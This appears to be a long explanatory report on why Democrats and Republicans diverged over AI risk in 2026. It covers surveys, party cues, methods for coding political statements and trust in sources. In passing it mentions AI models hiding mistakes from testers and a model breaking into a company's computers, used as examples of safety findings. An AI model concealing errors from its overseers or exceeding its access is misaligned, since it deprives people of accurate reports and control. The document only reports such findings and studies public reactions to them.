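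Democrats might also worry more because AI threatens the kind of work they do. Fortune (2026) reported an analysis by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, which found that 62 of the 100 counties most exposed to AI had voted Democratic in 2024. However, a county that votes Democratic can contain many Republicans. Bloom and Makridis measured each person's exposure, using an index of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could speed up. At the end of 2025, Democrats averaged 0.459 and Republicans 0.433. Across the whole sample, there was almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans with similar education in the same industry.

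A small difference in exposure could still start to matter as AI improves. In their original paper, Bloom and Makridis found that 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought technology or AI was likely to eliminate their job within five years, a difference that could easily be chance. In a later version, they report that a gap of 4.2 points had appeared by the first quarter of 2026. They say this is the only difference that education and jobs do not explain.

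### Who people expect to gain and lose

*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, Public Opinion Quarterly, 2026) surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023 about how they thought AI would affect the economy. The questions covered topics such as prices, product quality and hiring, and whether AI would help workers or replace them. The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers.

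*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) describes four groups: Complementers, who expect AI to make workers more capable; Substituters, who expect it to replace them; Skeptics, who doubt it will have the promised effects; and Uncertains. Substituters were more likely to support heavy regulation of AI, taxes on automation and restrictions on immigration. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. The groups also voted differently, and Borwein and colleagues conclude that these beliefs already divide voters "along existing partisan lines".

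The Substituters support both taxes on automation, which in American politics usually come from the left, and immigration restrictions, which usually come from the right. Someone who copied a party's program would be unlikely to support both, so expectations about who loses probably have some influence of their own. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* found that 1,100 local Canadian politicians and 5,510 of their constituents held systematically different theories of what AI would do. This is only weak evidence that people don't simply copy politicians, because local politicians are not the people who usually give party cues.

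It is harder to tell whether expectations about AI lead people to a party or the other way round. Dolan (2026) suggests in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that voters tend to adopt their leaders' views on new technology. That may be true, but surveying people only once cannot show it. The alignment measured in November 2023 also may not resemble the one in 2026, since Pew had found Republicans more worried about AI than Democrats that summer. Magistro and two of the other researchers have a grant to track these beliefs over two years.

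An experiment can show whether a politician's account of winners and losers changes what people want. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran one with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an invented politician, or no statement. The optimistic politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

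Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions that matched the statements. The table shows the changes compared with that group, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

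The pessimistic statement persuaded people that politicians should act, but it did not make them more willing to act themselves. Many more people said yes to a petition than went on to sign it, and only about 3% of the sample signed.

The statements brought optimists and pessimists closer together. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who started out pessimistic about AI and jobs, while the pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mostly among people who started out optimistic. Among people willing to sign a petition, the share choosing the balanced one rose by 3.9 points after the optimistic statement and 6.1 points after the balanced statement. But people over 65 and people in jobs highly exposed to AI became more divided.

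This narrowing was between optimists and pessimists, so it isn't direct evidence about the gap between parties. Battiston and colleagues also found no significant difference in how people of different political ideologies responded, which is more relevant to that gap. It seems that in late 2024 the left and right took in claims about AI and jobs in much the same way, whereas identity-protective reasoning would have led them to respond differently.

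The fieldwork ran from October 10 to November 4, 2024, just before Trump's re-election. The statements were about work and did not mention AI escaping control or causing a catastrophe. The researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining effect on policy preferences. According to the paper's subtitle, "politicizing AI" reduces mobilization, but a single statement from an invented politician is a mild form of politicization. By the autumn of 2026, people were hearing about AI from real politicians whom they already liked or disliked.

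### Values and the perception of risk

If values explained the gap, people on the left and right in other countries should disagree about AI too. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In one question, respondents rated how much they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7.

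People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points higher than people who saw it as more of an opportunity, with country, age, education, income, ideology and several other characteristics held constant. People on the left scored 0.09 points higher than people in the center, and people on the right scored 0.04 points lower, but neither difference was significant. The difference between left and right was 0.13 points, about a fifth of the difference associated with perceived risk.

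Holding perceived risk constant could have hidden some of ideology's influence. If being on the left made people see more danger in AI, and therefore support regulation, that influence would have appeared as an effect of perceived risk. This does not seem to have happened, because the correlation between ideology and perceived risk was only 0.10 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and people on the right saw slightly more risk. Perceived risk was also a weak predictor of support for regulation, with a correlation of just 0.11 before any adjustment.

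Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. A proposal was 12.5 percentage points more likely to be chosen across all seven countries, and 16.8 points more likely in the United States, if its goal was safety rather than innovation. They had predicted that people on the left would be more likely than people on the right to want governments in charge instead of technology companies, but they found only a modest difference.

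These results make it unlikely that economic ideology automatically divides people over AI. They are less informative about American parties, because the researchers measured ideology with three questions, about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, and combined answers from countries with very different politics.

American politicians were more divided. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) covers surveys from 2022 and 2023, when few national leaders had taken sides on AI. Republican officials were less supportive of government regulation of AI in general (a coefficient of −0.363 for each step on a scale from Democrat, through independent or other party, to Republican) and of rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair (−0.307). Around the same time, Republican voters were more worried about AI than Democratic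 voters. Values may therefore explain why the parties differ in their support for a law without explaining why they differ in how much they fear AI.

Even on regulation, values have a limited effect on Republican voters. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* describes a June 2026 poll by AIPI, which campaigns for tighter rules. In the poll, 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release. A general dislike of regulation may explain some of the 12-point gap, but most Republicans still supported the review. A party cue may have added to their support, since only weeks earlier Trump had signed an order asking companies to submit to voluntary reviews.

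### How party cues work

The standard account of party cues comes from the political scientist John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. People hear arguments from politicians and the news media, and those who follow politics more closely hear more of them. They tend to reject arguments that conflict with their own politics, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. They answer poll questions with whatever considerations come to mind. Zaller concluded that attentive people of both parties move together when leaders agree and move furthest apart when leaders disagree. Researchers would therefore look for the widest gap on AI among Democrats and Republicans who follow politics closely.

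Supporters can agree with their party's message without having been influenced by its cues. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, a study of 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) expected supporters of the German Greens to favor adjusting the output of AI systems for purposes such as safety and fairness, because the party had promoted strict rules on online content. But people who already wanted strict rules may have chosen the Greens for that reason, so even a correct prediction would not show that the party had persuaded anyone.

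Gabriel Lenz studied this problem in his 2012 book *Follow the Leader?* using surveys that interviewed the same people several times. If voters choose politicians for their policies, someone who learns that a favorite politician disagrees with them should start considering other politicians. Lenz found that voters more often kept supporting the politician and changed their view of the policy. To test this on AI, a pollster would need to have interviewed the same Republicans before and after Trump called the risks a hoax. If those who already liked him in the first interview became less worried by the second, and other Republicans did not, that would be good evidence that his supporters were following his cue.

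People can follow their party's leader and still listen to others. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested this in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, a large survey experiment on 24 policy issues. They wanted to know whether 48 messages containing arguments and evidence lost their effect when people also learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite side.

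An invented example shows what the researchers were looking for. Suppose an argument on its own raises Republican support for a policy by 5 points, and learning that Trump opposes the policy lowers it by 3. Hearing both should raise support by 2 points if Republicans weigh the two separately, but lower it by 3 if Trump's opposition makes them disregard the argument.

The results seemed to fit the first case. MIT Sloan, the business school where Rand taught, quotes him as saying that learning the leader's position "certainly did influence partisans' attitudes" but did not make them discount the arguments against it. In a separate summary, he writes that people treated cues and arguments as "two separate pieces of evidence". The pattern held across issues, demographic groups and types of cue. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, independently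 reran the analysis and got the same results, which also held up under several additional checks.

This is compatible with Lenz's evidence that leaders change their supporters' minds, but it counts against the stronger claim that an argument cannot persuade partisans once their leader has rejected it. A Republican may become less worried about AI risk after hearing Trump dismiss it, and still become more worried after reading a good report.

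The result may not apply to AI, however. People in the experiment learned where a leader stood, but they didn't hear the leader's reasons or hear commentators they trust repeat those reasons for weeks. A leader who calls a danger a hoax also attacks the evidence for it. If Carol believes Trump, she has grounds to think that the people reporting the danger are lying. She can then reason perfectly well and still be barely moved by a report, like Ben, who suspected that the company would report deception either way. Attacking the evidence could therefore make a finding less persuasive in a way that ordinary opposition to a policy does not.

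### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to attach a party cue to a finding about AI risk. The closest is probably a registered study, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026). Wang planned to recruit 600 to 800 people and finish on November 1, 2026. Participants think about an economic group they belong to, a cultural group they belong to, or neither. They then answer questions about AI policy and divide $100 between organizations that deal with different social and economic problems. The study could show whether the identity people have in mind affects their response to AI, but it doesn't give participants any party's position.

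Vaccine researchers have come closer to the right design. *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026) describes an experiment that tests two competing explanations, party cues and differences in how Democrats and Republicans process the same information. Participants read information about a new vaccine, misinformation about it, or misinformation followed by a correction. Using a new vaccine was sensible because people are less likely to already know their party's position on it.

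A similar experiment on AI could use a recent model test that few people have heard of. Researchers would randomly divide Democrats and Republicans into four groups:

- One group reads nothing.
- One reads about the test.
- One reads only that a leader of their party has dismissed the risks of AI.
- One reads both.

Participants then say whether they believe the result, how dangerous they think AI is and whether they support a particular law. The difference between the first and second groups shows how persuasive the finding is on its own, and the difference between the third and fourth shows how persuasive it is to people who have heard the leader. If the finding is much less persuasive to people who have heard the leader, the cue is blocking it, contrary to what Tappin and colleagues found for policy arguments. To test whether attacking the evidence does more damage than opposing regulation,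 some participants could read that the leader opposes AI regulation and others that the leader calls the evidence a hoax.

### What probably caused the gap of autumn 2026

The strongest clue to the cause of the gap is that it reversed. Republicans were more worried than Democrats in 2021 and 2023, when Biden was president. The parties were level in June 2025, a few months into Trump's second term, and by early 2026 Democrats were more worried. Neither party's values could easily have changed that much in three years, and party membership changes slowly too. Differences in values and membership may help explain why Democrats and Republicans answer particular questions differently, especially when a pollster makes them choose between caution and economic growth, but they are poor explanations for the reversal.

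Party cues fit the timing better. The Trump administration promoted AI from 2025 onwards, and Republicans came to view some AI companies more favorably than Democrats did. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The Washington Times (2026) also links the split over AI companies to the change of administration. Yet the gap was only 1 point for Anthropic, which had angered the administration by refusing to remove safeguards from its technology. If Republicans had warmed to technology companies because they value business and innovation, Anthropic should have benefited too. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Anthropic's reputation for caution may have appealed to voters for other reasons, and a company's reputation is not a measure of danger.

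The change over the summer also looks like the effect of a cue. The share of Republicans who thought AI was moving too quickly appears to have fallen between June and late September, while the Democratic share rose a little. The Hugging Face attack and the public alarm that followed gave supporters of both parties a reason to worry more, so the fall among Republicans suggests that something else reduced their concern, most likely the president's dismissal of the risks. But the comparison relies on two different pollsters, and neither followed the same people over time.

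Trump's remark in September cannot have created the whole gap, since Annenberg had found one in February and March. Earlier cues from his administration may have created it, but people could also have reacted to who was in power without listening to any politician's view of AI. Someone who distrusts the government has good reason to worry more about a technology it is supposed to control. In a March 2025 Pew Research Center survey (2025), Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes the new Democratic doubts as a reversal. If this distrust explains the worry, the partisan gap should shrink among people with equal confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. Pew asked about both confidence and concern in its 2026 surveys,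 so it may be possible to check this.

Beliefs about gains and losses from AI probably contribute to the gap too. The 4.2-point gap in fear of losing one's job appeared early in 2026, around the same time as the gap in general worry. It is much smaller than the gaps that pollsters found in the autumn, and it concerns people's own jobs rather than the country or the human race. Voters may also have changed their minds about who will gain, as technology executives grew closer to a Republican president. The 2023 survey by Borwein and colleagues is too old to show such a change, which would also be hard to separate from the effect of a party cue.

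There is good evidence that education, occupation and age explain only a small part of the autumn gap. On balance, the evidence also favors the view that cues from Trump and his administration widened the gap, but it is weaker, and how much they widened it is unknown. The next poll could help test this by asking respondents whether they had heard what the president said about AI in September. If Republicans who had missed the remark were as unworried as those who had heard it, the remark would be a poor explanation for the change since June.

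## Tracking how politicians and commentators describe AI risk research

A party cue can explain a change in public opinion only if party leaders gave the cue before opinion changed. Checking this requires a record of what politicians and commentators have said about AI risk and when. Researchers compile such records in discourse studies, which sort public statements into categories and count them. The categories are often *frames*, the aspects of a question that statements emphasize, such as jobs, children, China or extinction.

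Frames can also affect whether the parties cooperate. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators and examined debates over early AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Both parties could agree on a law at first, but agreement became harder once AI was tied to subjects they already fought over.

### How a discourse study works

A researcher's choice of whose words to study, and where to find them, can determine the answer. *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025) reports little polarization over AI on that social network. But Bluesky's users are politically similar, and people who disagree with them increasingly use other platforms, so the result is weak evidence about Democrats and Republicans. The type of document matters too. According to *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, an article in the libertarian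 magazine Reason, federal AI bills written by Republicans tend to regulate the technology's development, while those written by Democrats tend to target people who misuse it. Someone who read only the bills might conclude that Republicans are stricter than Democrats towards AI companies, but their speeches give a different impression.

The researcher then collects either every relevant statement from a period or a random sample of them. Striking quotations can show that a view exists, but not how common it is.

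Next, the researcher writes a codebook that defines each frame and explains how to handle borderline cases. Borrowing an existing scheme saves work but may leave gaps. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes a scheme by Gilardi and colleagues that divides AI news into four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism (roughly, the view that AI should advance as fast as possible), immediate societal risks, and balanced risks. None of the four clearly covers the accusation that researchers exaggerate danger for money.

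Coders then read each statement and assign a frame, ideally without knowing the speaker's party. Counting partisan phrases is faster but can fail. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) tested a model based on the 1,000 phrases that best separated Democrats from Republicans in congressional speeches. The model worked well on other congressional speeches but poorly on television news.

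Suppose a company reports that its newest model hid mistakes from its testers. A researcher randomly selects ten public statements about the report, five from each party, and two coders assign each statement one of three frames. They choose *rules* if the speaker argues that the report shows a need for regulation, *self-interest* if the speaker argues that somebody gains from the alarm, and *China* if the speaker argues that caution would help China.

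| Invented statement | Party | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. This is why we need a law and not a promise. | D | Rules | Rules |
| 2. We would pull a drug that failed a test like this. | D | Rules | Rules |
| 3. Every company should have to publish these results. | D | Rules | Rules |
| 4. They want you watching robots while your power bill doubles. | D | Self-interest | Self-interest |
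| 5. Fear sells their product. Regulate what they sell. | D | Self-interest | Rules |
| 6. Beijing won't stop because a lab in California had a bad week. | R | China | China |
| 7. If we slow down, our kids will live under Chinese AI. | R | China | China |
| 8. This company wants rules that only it can afford. | R | Self-interest | Self-interest |
| 9. Nobody should get to release this without a safety inspection. | R | Rules | Rules |
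| 10. China is racing us, so let's set standards and win. | R | China | Rules |

The coders agree on eight of the ten statements, but some of that agreement could be luck. Coder A chose the three frames four, three and three times, and Coder B six, two and two times. Two people choosing at random in those proportions would agree on

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 36%

of statements. *Cohen's kappa*, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

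(0.80 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here both disagreements involve statements with two frames, so the researcher could ask the coders to record a main frame and a secondary one.

Coder A classifies 60% of the Republican statements as being about China, while Coder B classifies 40% that way. Replacing one coder with the other would therefore change the measured share by 20 percentage points, even if Republicans' statements stayed the same.

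Suppose the researcher repeats the exercise three months later, again with Coder A, and all five Republican statements are about China. The share has risen from 60% to 100%, but the rise could easily be chance. Randomly splitting the ten Republican statements from both rounds into two groups of five would produce a difference at least this large 44% of the time.

A larger sample would reduce the effect of chance, but the share of statements about China could still rise without any speaker changing their message. A senator who always talks about China might have given more interviews in the second period, which a study could detect by following the same speakers. Republicans who wanted rules might have stopped talking about AI, which would raise China's share even if the number of statements about China stayed the same, so a study should report counts as well as shares. Even a real change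 in rhetoric would not prove that voters heard or believed it.

### What the studies found

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, applied this method to 1,514,950 speeches in 33 national parliaments, including the US House of Representatives, from January 2023 to April 2026. They used word lists in many languages to find 19,411 speeches that might be about AI. A language model then picked out 5,317 that connected AI to work and coded their frames, without being given the speaker's party.

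To check the model, the lead human coder read 538 speeches and agreed with it 97.8% of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work (kappa = 0.95). Kappa fell to 0.68 when a second person coded 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty. The model therefore classified clear cases very well, but classifying borderline speeches still required judgment.

Among speeches with a clear view of AI's effects on work, about nine in ten from the radical left called AI a threat. Liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical right parties each called it an opportunity in 80% to 86% of theirs. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often. A single speech could mention both. Of the responses politicians proposed, 55.2% were for investment and wider adoption, 21.8% for regulation or restriction, 20.6% for training and 2.3% for compensating people who lose out.

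Ideology divided these parliamentarians much more than it divided the voters in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, where left and right hardly differed on whether AI needs regulation. The questions were different, but the contrast suggests that politicians can divide over AI before their voters do.

Comparing parties of the same family, country and year, Chueri and Törnberg found governing parties somewhat more likely to call AI an opportunity and opposition parties more likely to call it a threat. This pattern resembles the reversal among American voters after Trump replaced Biden. However, the study doesn't show that taking office changes what a party says, and it is about jobs rather than safety research.

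Anusha Mathur, a journalist at the news outlet NOTUS, tried to classify every member of Congress by their public statements and bills. *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* reports results for 256 members as of June 2026. Nearly 70% of Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15% of each party held the opposite view.

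Mathur did the coding alone and calls it subjective. She originally classified a dozen more Democrats as critical, then moved them to "mixed" after their offices objected. The database included 134 Democrats, so the change lowered the critical share by about 9 points. Without it, the two parties would have looked about equally united. Someone studying party cues might prefer the original classification, because voters hear the public statements and never see the emails to a journalist. The objections also show that these Democrats did not want a reputation for opposing AI.

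Studies of the news show that two parties can use the same category of harm for opposite purposes. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analyzed 7,893 articles that 69 American news sites published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to sort the harms in each article into seven categories. They sorted the outlets by political leaning using an independent website's ratings.

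| Category of risk | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use of AI | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |

Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-leaning outlets did. Some of their articles were about chatbots treating conservatives unfairly, while left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software rejecting people of color. On malicious use, right-leaning outlets feared a government that would "make AI woke", and left-leaning outlets feared AI that would promote far-right content. When covering safety failures, left-leaning outlets tended to describe systems that don't work well enough, while right-leaning outlets tended to describe systems powerful enough to wipe out humanity.

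The right's interest in extinction risk fits the polls from 2023, when Republicans were more worried than Democrats. But right-leaning outlets supplied only 5.8% of the articles, or about 460, and the researchers could not collect paywalled articles. The sample also ends before Trump returned to office.

None of these studies counts how often each party describes AI safety research as a warning, a sales pitch or anything else. Evidence of who uses these descriptions comes mostly from individual statements.

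### Six descriptions of the research

People who campaign on AI safety describe AI risk research as a warning that should lead to binding rules, and so do some of the president's supporters. In May 2026 more than 60 of his allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, called for the government to test and approve AI models, according to *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers*, a collection of quotations chosen by the liberal watchdog Media Matters.

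The best argument for binding rules is that a company gains little by stopping alone. In a September poll, POLITICO asked people what they would do if they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* that 62% said they would stop and hope other labs did too, while 38% would carry on. If developers divided the same way, the ones who carried on could still cause the disaster, whereas a law could stop them all. Among opponents of such rules, Vince Fong, a Republican congressman from California, told NOTUS that more regulation now would "stifle innovation" and deprive the country of some of AI's benefits.

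People who accept every finding of AI risk research may still reject a pause if they expect China to carry on and take the lead. Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster, asks people who oppose data centers how they would feel about their grandchildren living under an all-powerful Chinese AI.

Matt Walsh, a host at the conservative outlet The Daily Wire, doubts that winning the AI race would be worth it if AI put millions out of work and gave officials and technology companies vast surveillance powers. The argument against slowing AI down also depends on how much time a safety measure takes. The United States might well lose its lead if it paused for several years, but it would be unlikely to lose it because of the 30-day assessments in Trump's June order.

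Some commentators describe AI risk research as **industry hype that distracts from present harms**. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that stories of catastrophe hide conflicts over electricity, water, labor and surveillance, and give industry insiders authority at the expense of democratic debate. Wilkins quotes the investor Steve Eisman, who accuses AI executives of trying to "manufacture a crisis". On the right, The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria. Everyone Else Loses* treats the extinction warning by Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, as a pitch for regulation.

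Concern about one AI danger does not seem to have crowded out concern about another in the states, though it plausibly could, since legislators have limited time. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by state AI committees with research papers, many of them on how people interact with computers. Only 13% of the committee reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57% of the papers, while 44% of the committee reports mentioned misinformation. Television news may be different. Some safety findings are also about present harms, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

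**A bid for rules that shut out rivals.** In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that would benefit it. This is an accusation of *regulatory capture*, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. If a license to develop AI cost $10 million a year, for example, a company worth hundreds of billions could easily afford it, but a startup with 20 employees might have to close. Critics on the left make a similar argument. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* warns that licensing and expensive compliance procedures could, depending on their design, favor the leading labs.

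That qualification matters because a law can exempt small developers. The leading companies also disagree about regulation. OpenAI's president helps fund Leading the Future, a political network that says regulation entrenches established companies. It would be strange for him to support it if safety rules clearly protected OpenAI from competitors. A company can also seek a self-serving law and still report its test results accurately.

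Some politicians and commentators describe AI safety research as a cover for political censorship. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and they could use the same methods to suppress opinions they dislike. Conservatives can point to a real example of political bias in Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of America's founding fathers as people of color. *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* (Hansen, 2026) finds that Fox News presents AI risk mainly as a threat from China, as overreach by "the Left" and as something individuals must handle for themselves.

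The studies by Hansen and by Allaham and colleagues show conservatives worrying that AI will be biased against them, which is different from accusing safety researchers of wanting censorship. Someone with this worry can still accept that a model broke into a company's computers, and can support testing models for such behavior while opposing any rule about what chatbots say about politics.

**Elites imposing danger on workers and families.** The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes populists, including Senator Hawley, who fear that a small, unaccountable elite will use AI to replace workers and harm children and communities. Greg Landsman, a Democratic congressman from Ohio, made a similar complaint to NOTUS about concentrated wealth, the cost of data centers and chatbots that say dangerous things to children.

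This argument is about consent, so it doesn't depend on extinction being likely. Executives choose how much risk to take and collect most of the profits, while people who never had a say could lose their jobs or worse. The reply is that ordinary people also stand to gain. The conservative commentator Ben Shapiro expects AI to raise productivity and lower prices. If he is right, slowing it would also deprive families of those gains without asking them. The populists' policies are less clear than their complaint, and The American Conservative calls their proposals on labor especially vague.

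### Factions within the parties

These descriptions differ within each party. In *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, Gage (2026) identifies six groups in AI politics. The last column of the table roughly matches the descriptions above.

| Faction | Position | Closest description of the research |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | AI will bring abundance, and one federal law should replace state rules | A bid to shut out rivals; a gift to China |
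| AI Safety | Advanced AI could be catastrophic | A warning that needs binding rules |
| AI Ethics | Bias and discrimination are the central safety problems | A distraction from present harms |
| AI Populists | The main problem is who controls AI | Elites imposing danger |
| MAGA Populists | Big Tech threatens children and communities | Elites imposing danger |
| Pragmatists | Concentrate on the wording of bills | None in particular |

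Gage drew these boundaries by judgment, and many people cross them. Beck, for example, signed at least one open letter calling for limits on AI but defends data centers as necessary to compete with China.

Republicans disagree most sharply over *preemption*, a federal measure that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. The Tech Right wants it, but much of Trump's base does not. The populists also turn the accusation of self-interest against Sacks, Trump's main AI adviser. In Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (November 2025), Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies calls him "a representative of Big Tech" whose interests conflict with those of the president's voters. It is often unclear who speaks for those voters. According to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), a group called Humans First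 says it represents them, but a source familiar with the administration said nobody in the group had any influence in the White House.

Democrats are also divided. In the September edition of her guide, Gage describes the ethics and safety camps competing for regulators' attention. Construction unions want the jobs that data centers bring, while many AI Populists want to stop building them. In June 2026 the Miami Herald described some Democrats in Congress moving towards compromise with Republicans and others towards sweeping regulation. Factions also disagree about what "safety" means. According to Gage, it means preventing extinction to the AI Safety faction, preventing discrimination to AI Ethics groups and protecting children to MAGA Populists, while the Tech Right sees it as a disguised attempt at regulatory capture. A researcher classifying statements would therefore be wrong to count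 every use of the word as support for AI safety research.

### Trump and leading Democrats in autumn 2026

Trump called AI risks a hoax in September 2026, but two weeks later his administration announced a voluntary accord with AI companies. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, 2026) describes his December 2025 order for officials to sue states that regulate AI and withhold money from them. A study that coded only his speeches would suggest that he rejects the research, while one that also coded his orders would show that he accepts some testing of models but opposes state regulation. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, openly disagrees with him about state regulation.

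Leading Democrats became more critical of AI over the year. *Democrats audition the AI backlash for 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports a count of technology mentions in nearly 30,000 posts on X and 3,868 press releases by possible presidential candidates, including Gavin Newsom, Kamala Harris and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Between January 1 and October 15, mentions nearly quadrupled in the posts and nearly tripled in the press releases. A nonprofit that campaigns for technology regulation commissioned the count, which did not include Republicans, so it can't show whether the parties diverged.

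Democrats' proposals ranged from making companies disclose more about their models to requiring kill switches. House Democrats also drafted a resolution against bailing out AI companies. Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats and proposed the ban on superintelligence, had said that AI was not inherently bad and that the question was who controls it. In the candidates' press releases, the most common technology topics were data centers and banning phones in schools. A voter could therefore have heard a lot of Democratic criticism of the industry without learning about any model tests.

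## Establishing which sources each party's supporters trust

Calling a finding hype, or a bid for favorable rules, attacks whoever reported it. How well the attack works depends partly on what people already think of that source. Someone presenting a finding can often choose which source the audience hears it from. If a test shows that an AI model hides its mistakes, the source could be the developer, a federal agency, a university team or a local pastor.

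Trust ratings are only a rough guide to that choice because people like Carol, the bookkeeper from Ohio, can consider a source competent without considering it honest. Judging whether an audience will believe a source involves asking whether they think it is competent, whether they think it is honest, whether they associate it with the other party, and what they think it would gain from the claim.

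### Government

In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans how confident they were that the US government would regulate AI effectively and that US companies would develop and use it responsibly. Pew had asked both questions in 2024, when Biden was president. The table shows the shares with little or no confidence. The gap is the Democratic share minus the Republican share.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
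|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI | 2024 | 70% | 54% | −16 |
| | 2026 | 61% | 74% | +13 |
| US companies to develop AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% | −1 |
| | 2026 | 53% | 65% | +12 |

The gap on government swung by

13 − (−16) = 29 points.

Democrats' loss of confidence accounts for 20 of those points and Republicans' gain for the other 9. If the 2024 survey was about as large as the 2026 one, the margin of error for the change in the gap is roughly 5 points, so chance cannot explain the swing.

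The simplest explanation is that people trust the government more when their own party runs it. Among supporters of the president's party, 54% had low confidence in 2024 and 61% did in 2026, an average of 57.5%. Among supporters of the other party, the figures were 70% and 74%, an average of 72%, which is 14.5 points higher. Across the two years, low confidence averaged 65.5% among Republicans and 64% among Democrats, so there is little sign that either party is inherently more skeptical.

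Two surveys cannot prove this, since much else changed between them. Democrats might have lost confidence because the Trump administration took a deregulatory approach to AI, which would be a judgment about policy. But trust also shifted when AP-NORC (2026) asked about information from federal agencies, a question unrelated to AI. Between 2024 and the summer of 2026, the share with at least a moderate amount of trust rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats, a 54-point change in the gap between the parties.

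Republicans' support for Trump does not fully extend to his AI policy. In the September poll *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of how he was handling his job, but 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were not sure. AI is also less partisan than older issues. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 22% of each party thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about as well as Trump, compared with 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans who thought the same about immigration.

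A Pew survey from March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, helps rule out another explanation, that Democrats had simply lost faith in regulators. Anderson and Bishop report the shares of respondents who trusted different governments to regulate AI effectively.

| Trust to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | 54% | 36% |
| The European Union | About 33% | 54% |

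Democrats trusted the EU to regulate AI more than they trusted the US, by 18 points, while Republicans trusted the EU less, by about 21 points. Democrats' doubts were therefore mainly about American regulators. Pew did not publish an earlier comparison by party with these figures, so it is unclear whether Democrats turned to the EU after Trump's return or had preferred it all along. Most people in both parties distrusted China to regulate AI (81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats). The 2024 and 2026 surveys used different wording, so their percentages are not directly comparable with these.

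The next change of party in the White House will again test whether people trust the government more when their own party holds the presidency. If they do, Democrats' trust in the government should rise and Republicans' should fall.

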